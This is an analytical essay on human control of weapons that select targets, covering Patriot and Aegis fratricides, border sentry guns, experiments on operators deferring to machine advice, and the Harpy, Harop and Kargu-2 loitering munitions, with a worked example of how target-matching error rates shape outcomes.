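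The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving data exchange between air-defence systems, and giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley's team had also called for more effective operator control and a fresh look at the expertise crews need, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail.

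By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of decisions to engage, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and begun teaching operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks its most important step was accepting that the system is not always right. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

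### The Vincennes

Most of these remedies gave people a larger role in decisions to fire, which helps only if they read the data correctly. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely correct data from Aegis when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

Members of the Vincennes crew reported a Mode II signal with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the ship's data tapes show a Mode III signal, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Another American ship, the USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the crew also believed the climbing airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter. The crew had just clashed with Iranian patrol boats, and the Navy's investigation suggested that stress, "task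 fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, so they may have read the data as an attack because they expected one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* notes that they had completed a full year of Aegis training, including simulated combat, but had never experienced the pressure of a real battle.

The design of the system may have contributed too. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, which is not a strong source, the computer had merged the airliner's track with one from the Sides and adopted the number used by the Sides. It then gave the airliner's old number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. If this account is right, the data were correct but described a different aircraft from the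 one the captain meant.

Neither a person nor software is reliably better at deciding when to fire. Software that blocked firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal would have saved Flight 655. But the Tornado met all of the Patriot's criteria for a missile, and a person who ignored the software would have saved the aircraft.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired missiles at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea as they approached the carrier Harry S. Truman to land. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the cruiser mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis were firing at the carrier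 group.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system listed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The ship's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks, but the watch team wrongly believed both were working. As with the Tornado, a technical fault prevented friendly aircraft from being identified as friendly. The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us".

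The Station HYPO blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before firing and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply. If so, this safeguard relied on the same faulty IFF.

Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but not the IFF faults. But a Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers.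 Another said that correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shooting had cost more than $55 million.

### Who decided to fire at the Tornado

When a person authorises fire on a false classification, the decision is only partly theirs. The Patriot software had classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria that its programmers had not tailored to Iraq. The crew were in effect deciding whether to fire at a missile coming towards them, and their rules and training had all but settled the answer. Much of the decision therefore lay with whoever set those criteria, wrote the self-defence rules, trained crews to trust the system and put a battery into action without its communications equipment.

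The crew could still have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado. But nothing on their screens gave them a reason to, and if they had guessed wrong, they could have been killed. An approval is a real decision about the target only if the person has some evidence that the software has not already used, and enough time and authority to refuse because of it. The Patriot crew had a minute but almost no such evidence. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not realise that he was approving a shot.

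The two ships' captains had much more information. The Gettysburg investigation found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, but also that his team had failed to help him understand the situation. The Vincennes crew could have stopped the attack using evidence already in the ship's own system.

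## Border sentry guns that wait for human approval

A border sentry gun is a turret with cameras and a machine gun that watches a strip of ground for people. It usually raises an alarm when it detects someone, and an operator in a control centre decides whether to shoot. The operator has far more time to decide than the crew of a Phalanx or a Patriot. The South Korean Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. From the night-time range, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take about 26 minutes to reach the gun, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour would take a little over two minutes.

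An attacker with a rifle need not come that close, but the main argument for letting the Phalanx fire by itself, that no sailor could react in time, is much weaker on a border. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name for these guns, because their autonomy serves mainly to keep a constant watch.

### From detection to approval

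In 2017 such guns were rare. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, from two countries that had both started development for border security.

| | SGR-A1 | Sentry Tech | Super aEgis II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Samsung, South Korea | Rafael, Israel | DODAAM, South Korea |
| Development completed | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Reported use by 2017 | Trials in Afghanistan and Iraq, then retired | Israel's border with Gaza | Air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
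| After it detects a person | Alerts an operator, who takes over (accounts differ) | Alerts an operator, who takes over | Depends on the mode its owner has set |

All three use both ordinary and infrared cameras. The software looks for heat and movement typical of a person, and the Super aEgis II can then lock on to that person. Its turret turns through a full circle at up to 60 degrees a second, and a laser measures the range. The SGR-A1 could reportedly also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothing.

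With the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, the operator takes control once the alarm sounds. The operator watches and listens through the gun's video and audio equipment, warns the person, sees how they react and then decides whether to fire. The SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least an operator and a commander for each gun.

The target profile of these guns is little more than "a human being". They detect heat and movement, which could come from a farmer or a refugee as easily as from an armed infiltrator, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the guns cannot tell civilians from soldiers. By contrast, a Phalanx's profile excludes most of what flies near a ship, because few harmless objects head straight for the ship at high speed. A sentry gun's software only finds people, so the operator's approval is the only step at which anyone asks who a person is and decides whether to target them.

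### Approval as a software setting

Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 could also fire without an operator. Some say it had an automatic mode, while Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it could reportedly only alert a person. Their evidence is thin, since the source they cite is a 2007 Jane's Defence Weekly article about Israel's deployment of Sentry Tech. Sources also disagree on where the gun was deployed. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that neither Korean gun has ever stood in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, yet they also cite a 2010 Stars and Stripes article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

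Inspecting the hardware closely might not settle the question about the firing mode. A gun that waits for approval and one that fires by itself can have the same cameras, motors and firing circuit. The difference is in whether the software, after a match, only sounds an alarm or also sends the command to fire. Each account could also be true of a different version of the gun.

The Super aEgis II is a better-documented example. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out every step by itself, and gave it a speech interface so that it could question and warn people. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised it to offer three modes. In the approval mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. In the veto mode, an operator supervises and can override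 the gun. In the third mode, nobody supervises it in real time. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the approval mode, a claim that Boulanin and Verbruggen take from a 2015 BBC article.

Under the Red Cross definition, the same gun is an autonomous weapon in two of these modes and not in the third. A treaty that banned weapons by model would therefore be hard to apply to it, and an inspector could examine the gun without learning which mode it was in the night before. A tamper-proof log of the settings would help, if the owner agreed to share it.

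Owners can also switch a sentry gun to automatic firing later, as Patriot crews did with their systems in 1991. A commander who expects an attack on an air base that night may see good reasons to do so, and changing a setting takes much less effort than buying a new weapon. Whoever controls the setting decides in advance whether an operator must approve each shot. The password also offers less protection if it unlocks the gun for a whole shift, because the manual command is then the only safeguard on each shot.

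Lawyers disagree about whether using the unsupervised mode is ever lawful. Boulanin and Verbruggen report one view that it is always unlawful because the gun cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack is proportionate. On another view, it could be lawful where nobody would reasonably expect civilians and the circumstances justified force. The usual example is the Demilitarized Zone, although Boulanin and Verbruggen say the armistice forbids the guns there.

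### What people do when the machine disagrees

Even when a sentry gun needs an operator's approval to fire, the operator can still approve every request. Several recent experiments test how readily people abandon their own judgement about a target when a machine contradicts it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. The participant then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and say how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, after which the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers showed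 participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but its advice was actually random.

The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and a humanoid robot, either life-sized in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference. The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced reversals in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy dropped from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants reversed almost as often when a machine gave its verdicts only in a text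 box (65.1 per cent) as when a talking humanoid gave them (67.9 per cent).

The task made it fairly reasonable to defer to the robot. Participants could not look at the symbols again, so the robot's opinion was the only new evidence they could get. They were unsure of their answers, with an average initial confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less sure than those who kept them. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If it had been better, changing the answer would often have been right. Their mistake was to believe the robot was competent without any evidence, and nobody told them during the task which answers had been correct.

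Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests with trained personnel. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a confident colleague. Holbrook and colleagues mention making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation as a possible remedy. But their participants had already chosen an answer, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, and that alone did not prevent them from deferring to it.

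A larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), did include human advisers. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

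Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. The results roughly followed this pattern. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The estimate for the last group may rest on few people, because only 25 respondents in the whole sample answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

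These percentages are lower than Holbrook's partly because they have a different base. Across all rounds with advice, human or AI, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Random advice should contradict the first answer in about half of the rounds, and few people change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so participants probably gave way in about 45 per cent of disagreements. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing, and someone with that score has good reason to take advice.

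### Military cadets

These participants did not have to be soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check an AI's advice against the picture and a guide.

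The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9 per cent. These shares seem to include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model estimates about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were more likely to change their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

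The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people ignore good advice from an AI more often than they follow bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because the paper appears to count every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The paper counts 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice: if 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received advice in 44 per cent of them, there would be about 519. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

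The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, though the statistical model adjusts for this. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also identifying aircraft in a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, which differs from the conditions an operator faces on a night shift.

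Cadets changed their minds more readily when the question was a moral one. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same with the robot (49 per cent) as with the human (48 per cent). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

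The dilemma had no correct answer, so a change of mind was not an error. Every cadet also received advice, so it is unknown how many would have changed their choice just because they were asked again. Still, it is a little alarming that so many cadets switched their choice one way and then the other on a question about millions of deaths, without learning any new facts. The similar results for robot and human suggest that some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary readiness to take a teammate's advice.

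### What the experiments imply for a sentry gun

People deferred most in Holbrook's task, where they could not check the answer. Wrong advice misled far fewer people in the easy aircraft rounds, where they could look at the picture. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but this pattern fits the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had almost no evidence apart from the system's output.

A sentry-gun operator is better off in this respect. The operator has a live picture, can talk to the person and can wait for a reaction. The software reports only that somebody is there, which the operator can confirm by looking, and does not classify that person as an enemy. Approval can therefore be a real decision about the target, provided the operator has time for each alarm. An operator watching ten guns would lose some of this advantage.

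Better software could also make the operator's judgement less independent. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DODAAM was reportedly working on an update that would let the Super aEgis II identify a person as friend or foe from their uniform. The operator would then see the system's verdict along with the picture, which may be too poor to check the verdict against at 2 kilometres on a dark night. This would be much closer to the task in the experiments, and perhaps harder, because the participants formed their own opinion before they heard the machine's. High accuracy would not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

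None of the experiments tested what happens when the machine misses something. If the gun fails to detect a person, no alarm sounds and the operator may never look. With a weapon that waits for approval, this error does not kill anyone directly, but it could let an attacker through. An army that has replaced its sentries with cameras would depend on the software to prevent that.

### The feedback path in "human in the loop"

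A design that requires human approval is usually called "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this phrase makes AI systems sound safe without specifying what the human does. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

Wilson and colleagues trace the phrase "in the loop" to control engineering. In a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, a human supervisor joins the circuit of sensors, controller and actuators, sees what the machine is doing and can correct it. The loop is a real path that returns to where it began. Most AI systems that help with decisions, for example in healthcare or finance, have no such path, Wilson and colleagues say. Information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but its result does not routinely come back. The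 phrase also has an everyday meaning, they add. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information but doesn't normally expect you to act on it. A company can use the phrase to mean only that a person is kept informed, while its customers think that person can correct the machine.

Their paper mentions weapons only in passing, and a sentry gun fits the engineering metaphor better than most of the systems they criticize. An operator who shouts a warning and sees someone raise their hands is getting feedback in exactly Sheridan's sense. Feedback is much weaker after a shot. The camera shows that the person fell, but not whether they were an infiltrator or a lost farmer. Unless someone investigates and reports back, the operator cannot learn from the case or find out which kinds of alarm the software tends to get wrong. Participants in Holbrook's experiments were in the same position,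 and they kept trusting a robot that was guessing.

Wilson and colleagues also doubt that adding a person improves the result. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision-making tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it when the people were at least as good. If this holds for weapons, human approval will become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as recognition software improves.

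But there are reasons to require approval besides accuracy. It lets a person refuse, and some people do. Even in Holbrook's experiments, participants stuck to their own answer in 42 and 33 per cent of disagreements, and they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Approval also keeps the gun from firing while the operator hesitates, whether or not the operator is a better judge than the software, and on a border a few minutes' delay may be enough for someone to turn back.

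The third advantage, that approval leaves somebody to blame, is more doubtful. An operator who expects to answer for a death may look harder at the screen. But Ben Green, a researcher quoted by Wilson and colleagues, warns that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. After the Patriot shot down the F/A-18, an Army board blamed an officer who had not realised that his order would launch a missile. Blaming a sentry gun's operator is fair if the operator could see the person and had time to refuse. If the software labelled a blurred figure as an enemy while the operator was handling ten other alarms, more of the blame would belong to whoever chose the software and the staffing.

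## Loitering munitions that search for a type of target

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Unlike a sentry gun, which watches one strip of ground and waits for an operator, the Israeli Harpy flies to an area out of its crew's sight, searches for enemy radars and attacks one without anybody's approval. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people steered most loitering munitions by remote control. Only four models in service, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch, and these were the only offensive weapons known to do so.

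### How the Harpy finds a radar

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had destroyed air defences with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. Such missiles work best when somebody knows roughly where the radar is. The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

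The Harpy is launched from a canister on the ground or on a ship and follows satellite coordinates or a pre-programmed route to the area in which it may attack. There it switches on its seeker, a receiver that picks up radar pulses. The software compares the signal with stored signatures of enemy radars, which make up the target profile. If the signal matches one of them, the weapon dives on its source and explodes. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, weapons of this type may also have rules for ranking targets, so that they search for a preferred type first and then a secondary one if they cannot find it. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

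The Harpy needs no human action after launch. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Loitering munitions vary greatly in how long they can search. The American Switchblade can circle for ten minutes, and the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can circle for nine hours.

The long search matters because radar crews can hide by switching off. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reproduces an article by James Vincent of The Verge that explains this. A fast missile flies past while the radar is off, but a Harpy can wait for the radar to come back on. A crew that knows a Harpy is overhead can survive by keeping its radar off, but then it can't use the radar to guard the airspace, which already gives the attacker much of what he wanted.

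Germany, Britain and the United States all started developing similar weapons but cancelled the projects. Cost and technical problems played a part, but Boulanin and Verbruggen consider the controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### The Harop and its operator

The Harop, an upgrade of the Harpy, can work in the same way against radars. In another mode, it uses ordinary and infrared cameras to search for other targets, such as armoured vehicles, while an operator supervises. The operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact and order the weapon to resume circling, destroy itself or, in some cases, fly home.

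Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian targets, including artillery, air-defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. An operator was reportedly in the loop. A bus emits no radar pulses, so the Harop could not have selected it by matching signals to a radar library. Presumably the operator saw the bus on a screen and judged, rightly or wrongly, that it was a proper target.

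"In the loop" is also an imprecise description of this mode, because it could mean that the operator chooses the vehicle to attack or that the software chooses it and the operator can only call off the dive. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe supervision and a power to abort, which could fit either arrangement. The difference would matter if jamming cut the radio link, since only a weapon whose software chooses the vehicle could continue the attack.

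The same doubt applies to the Mini Harpy, a 45-kilogramme weapon that combines the Harpy's radar seeker with the Harop's cameras. Janes quotes IAI as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack. But IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) also advertises automatic search and engagement of "targets of all types", still or moving.

### What the commander chooses at launch

| Choice | Harpy | Harop with an operator selecting the target |
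|---|---|---|
| Setting the target profile | People load radar signatures before launch | People define target types before launch |
| Activating the weapon | A commander orders the launch into an area | A commander orders the launch into an area |
| Selecting a particular target | Software, from the signals it receives | The operator, from the camera picture |
| Releasing force | Software, by starting the dive | The operator, who can still abort |

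The commander who launches a Harpy decides what type of target it may attack, where it may search and for how long, but not which radar it will hit or when. If three radars of the right type are in the area, which one it hits may depend on which crew switches theirs on first.

Launching a Harpy differs from firing a missile at a known target beyond the horizon, even though neither weapon needs further orders after launch. Just before firing, a missile crew can check whether there is a school next to the target. Nobody can check the surroundings of a Harpy's target in advance, because nobody knows yet which target it will attack. The commander could check the whole search area instead, which is feasible for a few square kilometres of desert but much harder for a province.

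### A worked example with 1,000 vehicles

Radar signals make an unusually good target profile. Analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent, in an article that Rešlová reproduces, that a child in the street does not carry a high-powered radar. Software that identifies targets from images could mistake the child for a soldier.

Suppose a loitering munition searches for military vehicles with a camera. There are 1,000 vehicles in its area, of which 10 are military. Its software detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will then match 9 of the 10 military vehicles and about 10 of the 990 civilian ones (990 × 0.01 = 9.9). The chance that a given match is military is

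9 ÷ (9 + 9.9) = 0.48, or 48 per cent.

Software that correctly identifies 99 per cent of civilian vehicles produces slightly more wrong matches than right ones, because there are 99 civilian vehicles for each military one. The many friendly flights over Iraq in 2003 had a similar effect on the Patriot. If a munition with one warhead comes across the vehicles in random order and dives on its first match, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

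People can change these results without touching the camera or the warhead. The figures below are also invented.

| Setting | Military vehicles matched | Civilian vehicles matched | Share of matches that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Higher threshold: detects 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Lower threshold: detects 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.8 | 49.5 | 17% |
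| Smaller area: 100 vehicles, 8 of them military | 7.2 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Longer search: 500 more civilian vehicles arrive in each of four hours | 9 | 29.9 | 23% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds about three military vehicles and almost 50 civilian ones to the matches. Whoever lowers the threshold, perhaps in an office years before the war, decides how many wrong matches to accept for each extra correct one, without choosing any particular truck. An engineer may not even think of this as a decision about civilians, since on a test range it looks like an adjustment to the detection rate.

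If the commander draws the search area tightly around a place with many military vehicles, the share of correct matches rises to about the same level as with the higher threshold, with no change to the software. But the commander needs to know where the vehicles are, and one reason to buy a weapon that searches is that commanders often lack this information.

During a longer search, more traffic enters the area and the software checks the vehicles already there more times. If each check carried an independent 1 per cent risk of a false match, ten checks of each of the 990 civilian vehicles would wrongly flag about 95 of them. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because a water tanker that resembles a missile launcher in one picture will probably resemble one in the next. Repeated checks would therefore add fewer false matches than this calculation suggests, but they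 would not correct the error about the tanker.

The detection rates may not hold in the field. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that target-recognition software gets rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. If a false-match rate of 1 per cent on a test range rises to 5 per cent in a town, about 50 vehicles are wrongly flagged instead of about 10, and the commander may see no sign of this before launch.

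Nobody selects the particular truck that the munition hits, but people choose the threshold, area and duration that affect how likely a truck is to be hit. The ICRC cites a distinction between "control by design", which people exercise during development, and "control in use", which they exercise when they activate and operate a weapon. Here, the threshold is mostly control by design, while the area and duration are control in use. An investigator would therefore need to ask both whether the commander followed procedure and whether the software met its specification.

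### Predicting the process and predicting the outcome

The ICRC considers a weapon predictable in the narrow sense if its user knows how it works, and in the broad sense only if the user also knows what will result from activating it. By these definitions, a landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense. Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system fails to work as intended.

The ICRC applies these ideas to anti-radar loitering weapons. Such a weapon might be reliable, because it always detects the right signature and dives on it, and predictable in the narrow sense, because it attacks nothing else. Its user still does not know which radar it will attack, when or where, or whether there are civilians nearby. A radar on the roof of an apartment block can match the target profile as well as one on a bare hill.

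The vehicle example suggests that predictability in the broad sense comes in degrees. A commander who knows the detection rates and the mix of traffic can forecast about 19 matches, roughly half of them wrong, but not which vehicles they will be. If he does not know the mix of traffic, he cannot forecast the number of matches or the share that will be wrong, and even a thorough knowledge of the software will not tell him whether he is sending the weapon mostly against soldiers or delivery drivers.

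An engineer can look up what will count as a match in a stored list of radar signatures. An image classifier, however, learns its rule from examples, and the ICRC warns that its user often cannot know how it reaches a result. Kallenborn mentions a study in which changing a single pixel radically changed a machine-vision system's output.

Defenders of such weapons can answer that outcomes in war have always been uncertain. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that many munitions already reach people without human supervision at the moment of impact. He asks why a drone that selects lawful targets accurately should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits people en masse. His challenge is fair if the drone is as accurate as he assumes, but an artillery crew chooses the place and time of the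 explosion and can hold fire if a convoy of refugees enters the area. A commander has much less to base such a judgement on when the place and time of the strike stay open for nine hours after launch.

### Limits on area and duration

A commander who cannot choose the target can still restrict what the weapon is able to find. The ICRC accepts that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and time of operation can make the consequences of using it more predictable. In a 2021 statement, which Rešlová reproduces, it recommended such limits in law, as well as bans on some types of autonomous weapon. The limits would cover how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, partly so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack.

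A limit on duration works because a commander's information goes out of date. Suppose a reconnaissance drone shows a valley empty of civilians at noon. Little is likely to have changed by a quarter past twelve, but a munition that searches until nine in the evening will still be there when farmers drive home. A limit on area keeps the weapon within ground that somebody has examined, as long as its navigation works. A limit on the number of munitions caps the damage if the commander is wrong about the place.

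Nasu thinks a commander can meet the law's requirements by confining a drone to a place where nobody expects civilians and taking every feasible precaution to keep it that way. In his view, nobody then needs to supervise the drone in real time or exercise judgement at the moment of engagement.

Nasu's own article contains the best objection. Soldiers who surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, become unlawful targets wherever they are, so no boundary on a map can separate them from lawful targets. Nasu suggests that software might recognise that someone has dropped a rifle, but a wounded soldier may be unable to drop one. He adds that using a system known to be incapable of sparing such people could amount to an order to give no quarter, which international law prohibits.

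Limits on area and time give much stronger control over a weapon that searches for radars than over one that searches for soldiers. A radar crew can stop matching a Harpy's target profile by switching the radar off, but soldiers have no equivalent way to stop matching a profile of a person.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition has hunted soldiers by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can steer it, or it can navigate on its own and use image recognition to classify objects, including people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli used the Kargu-2 against those of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar.

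The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It named the attackers as unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

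Two months later, newspapers and websites reported on the passage. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select targets on its own had attacked soldiers. It then said that, if confirmed, this would probably be the first known case of a weapon based on machine learning being used to kill.

The Panel's wording establishes much less than that. The "or" means that either a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone could have carried out any given attack. A munition that does not require a data link may still have one, and an operator may be using it. The Panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Vincent's article applies the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but in the original the phrase follows a remark about Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them.

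The date is uncertain too. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) dates the Kargu-2's use to March 2020, but the Panel gave 27 March as the start of the offensive and placed the attacks some time after it. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 under 27 May and a Harpy, which received far less attention, under 6 April.

It is also unclear how the Panel could have known what mode the drones were in. The French defence blog Theatrum Belli notes that the Panel's experts collected most of their evidence from a distance, because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied largely on testimony and social media. The blog argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the experts could hardly have established that the drones were flying fully autonomously. A wreck could show that a Kargu-2 had been there, but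 probably not whether a person or the drone had chosen the target.

Turkish sources deny the claim. The EurAsian Times reports that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir says that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew to their target areas autonomously and that operators on the ground then decided on the strikes. All of these people had an interest in denying the story. But the military sources also confirmed that Turkish-made Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, an awkward admission because the country was under an arms embargo.

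Outside experts have mostly declined to choose between the two accounts. Kallenborn reads the Panel's report as heavily implying autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told Vincent that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same offensive, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

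The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that it is impossible to say whether the drones crossed the threshold. It thinks they could probably tell people from cars and buildings. If they merely locked on to something and followed it, they would be closer to a heat-seeking missile, or to the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack on a target the operator has picked. Someone watching from the ground could not have told the difference, and UNIDIR puts little trust in contractors' boasts about artificial intelligence or armies' assurances about human control.

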